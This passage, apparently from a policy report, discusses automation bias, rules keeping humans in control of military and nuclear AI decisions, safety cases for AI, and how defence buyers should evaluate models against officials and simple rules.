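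A more reliable model can let more errors through, because its user may check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its user catches 80 per cent of them. Two errors get through. If a better model makes only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, but its user has relaxed and catches 40 per cent of them, three get through.

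### Official rules and safety cases

Official rules generally keep people responsible for the use of force. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over autonomous weapons. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, also described by Kahn and colleagues, urges states to train personnel well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. A provisional text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, also calls for measures against automation bias.

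Governments have made more specific promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that several nations have given such assurances but doubts that they resolve the issue for every nuclear power. Stanford HAI mentions a bipartisan 2023 American bill that would have denied federal funding to AI systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

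A rule that covers only the final decision still allows AI systems to influence that decision a great deal. In the war against Iran, American forces reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes. A commander who approves a recommendation within minutes satisfies a requirement for human control, even if they had no time to check it.

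Safety-critical industries handle this kind of risk with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. Wargame organisers could be required to make a similar case before their results inform policy. They would have to give evidence for a specific claim, such as that the model plays Russia realistically enough to help choose between two defence plans, and not just for the general claim that it is good at wargames.

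*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) sets related conditions for simulating whole societies. It argues that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate populations without their participation, or simulate without accountability. It also asks developers to publish reports on how they built and used a simulation. The participation condition can't apply to an adversary, which won't help its opponent model it, but someone should still be accountable for a policy based on a misleading game.

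A safety case is only as good as its evidence, and the method is new to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that none of the research it lists on safety cases for AI alignment had gone through formal peer review.

### The comparison a buyer should require

A defence ministry or security agency that wants to delegate a decision should see how the following perform on the same cases:

- the officials who would otherwise decide, without the model
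- similar officials with the model's advice
- the model alone
- a simple fixed rule
- people with no relevant training

The first three show whether the model improves decisions, and whether it does so when it advises people or only when it decides alone. The fixed rule helps avoid paying for a complicated system that does no better than a simple one. The scores of untrained people show whether a high score requires expertise.

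The buyer should count each type of error separately, because some cost more than others. Suppose human analysts reviewing 1,000 alerts on a network raise 10 false alarms and miss 10 intrusions, while a model raises 2 false alarms and misses 12 intrusions. The model makes 14 errors and the analysts make 20. But if a missed intrusion costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the model's errors cost as much as 242 false alarms and the analysts' errors as much as 210. The officials responsible have to set those costs before they see the results, or they may choose costs that favour the system they already prefer.

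The comparison should also report how often the model is wrong on the same cases as the officials, and on the same cases as any other model that will check its work. Testers should present each case several times in different words, without telling the model what the test is for. They should make some of the advice given to officials deliberately wrong, to measure how often the officials catch it.

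The evidence also has to match the seller's claim. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) ranks types of evidence by the claims they can support. Hand-picked demonstrations show only that something is possible, and a controlled benchmark supports comparisons on that benchmark. To claim that a system works on real software, a seller has to test it in working projects with realistic attacks. By this standard, a high score on a question-and-answer test of network security doesn't justify letting a model reconfigure a network by itself.

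An agency could carry out the whole comparison for sorting network alerts, because it can usually find out afterwards which alerts were real. It could not do so for a decision to use nuclear weapons, because there are no past cases on which to score the model or the officials, and simulated crises, however many are run, cannot show how closely they match a real one.
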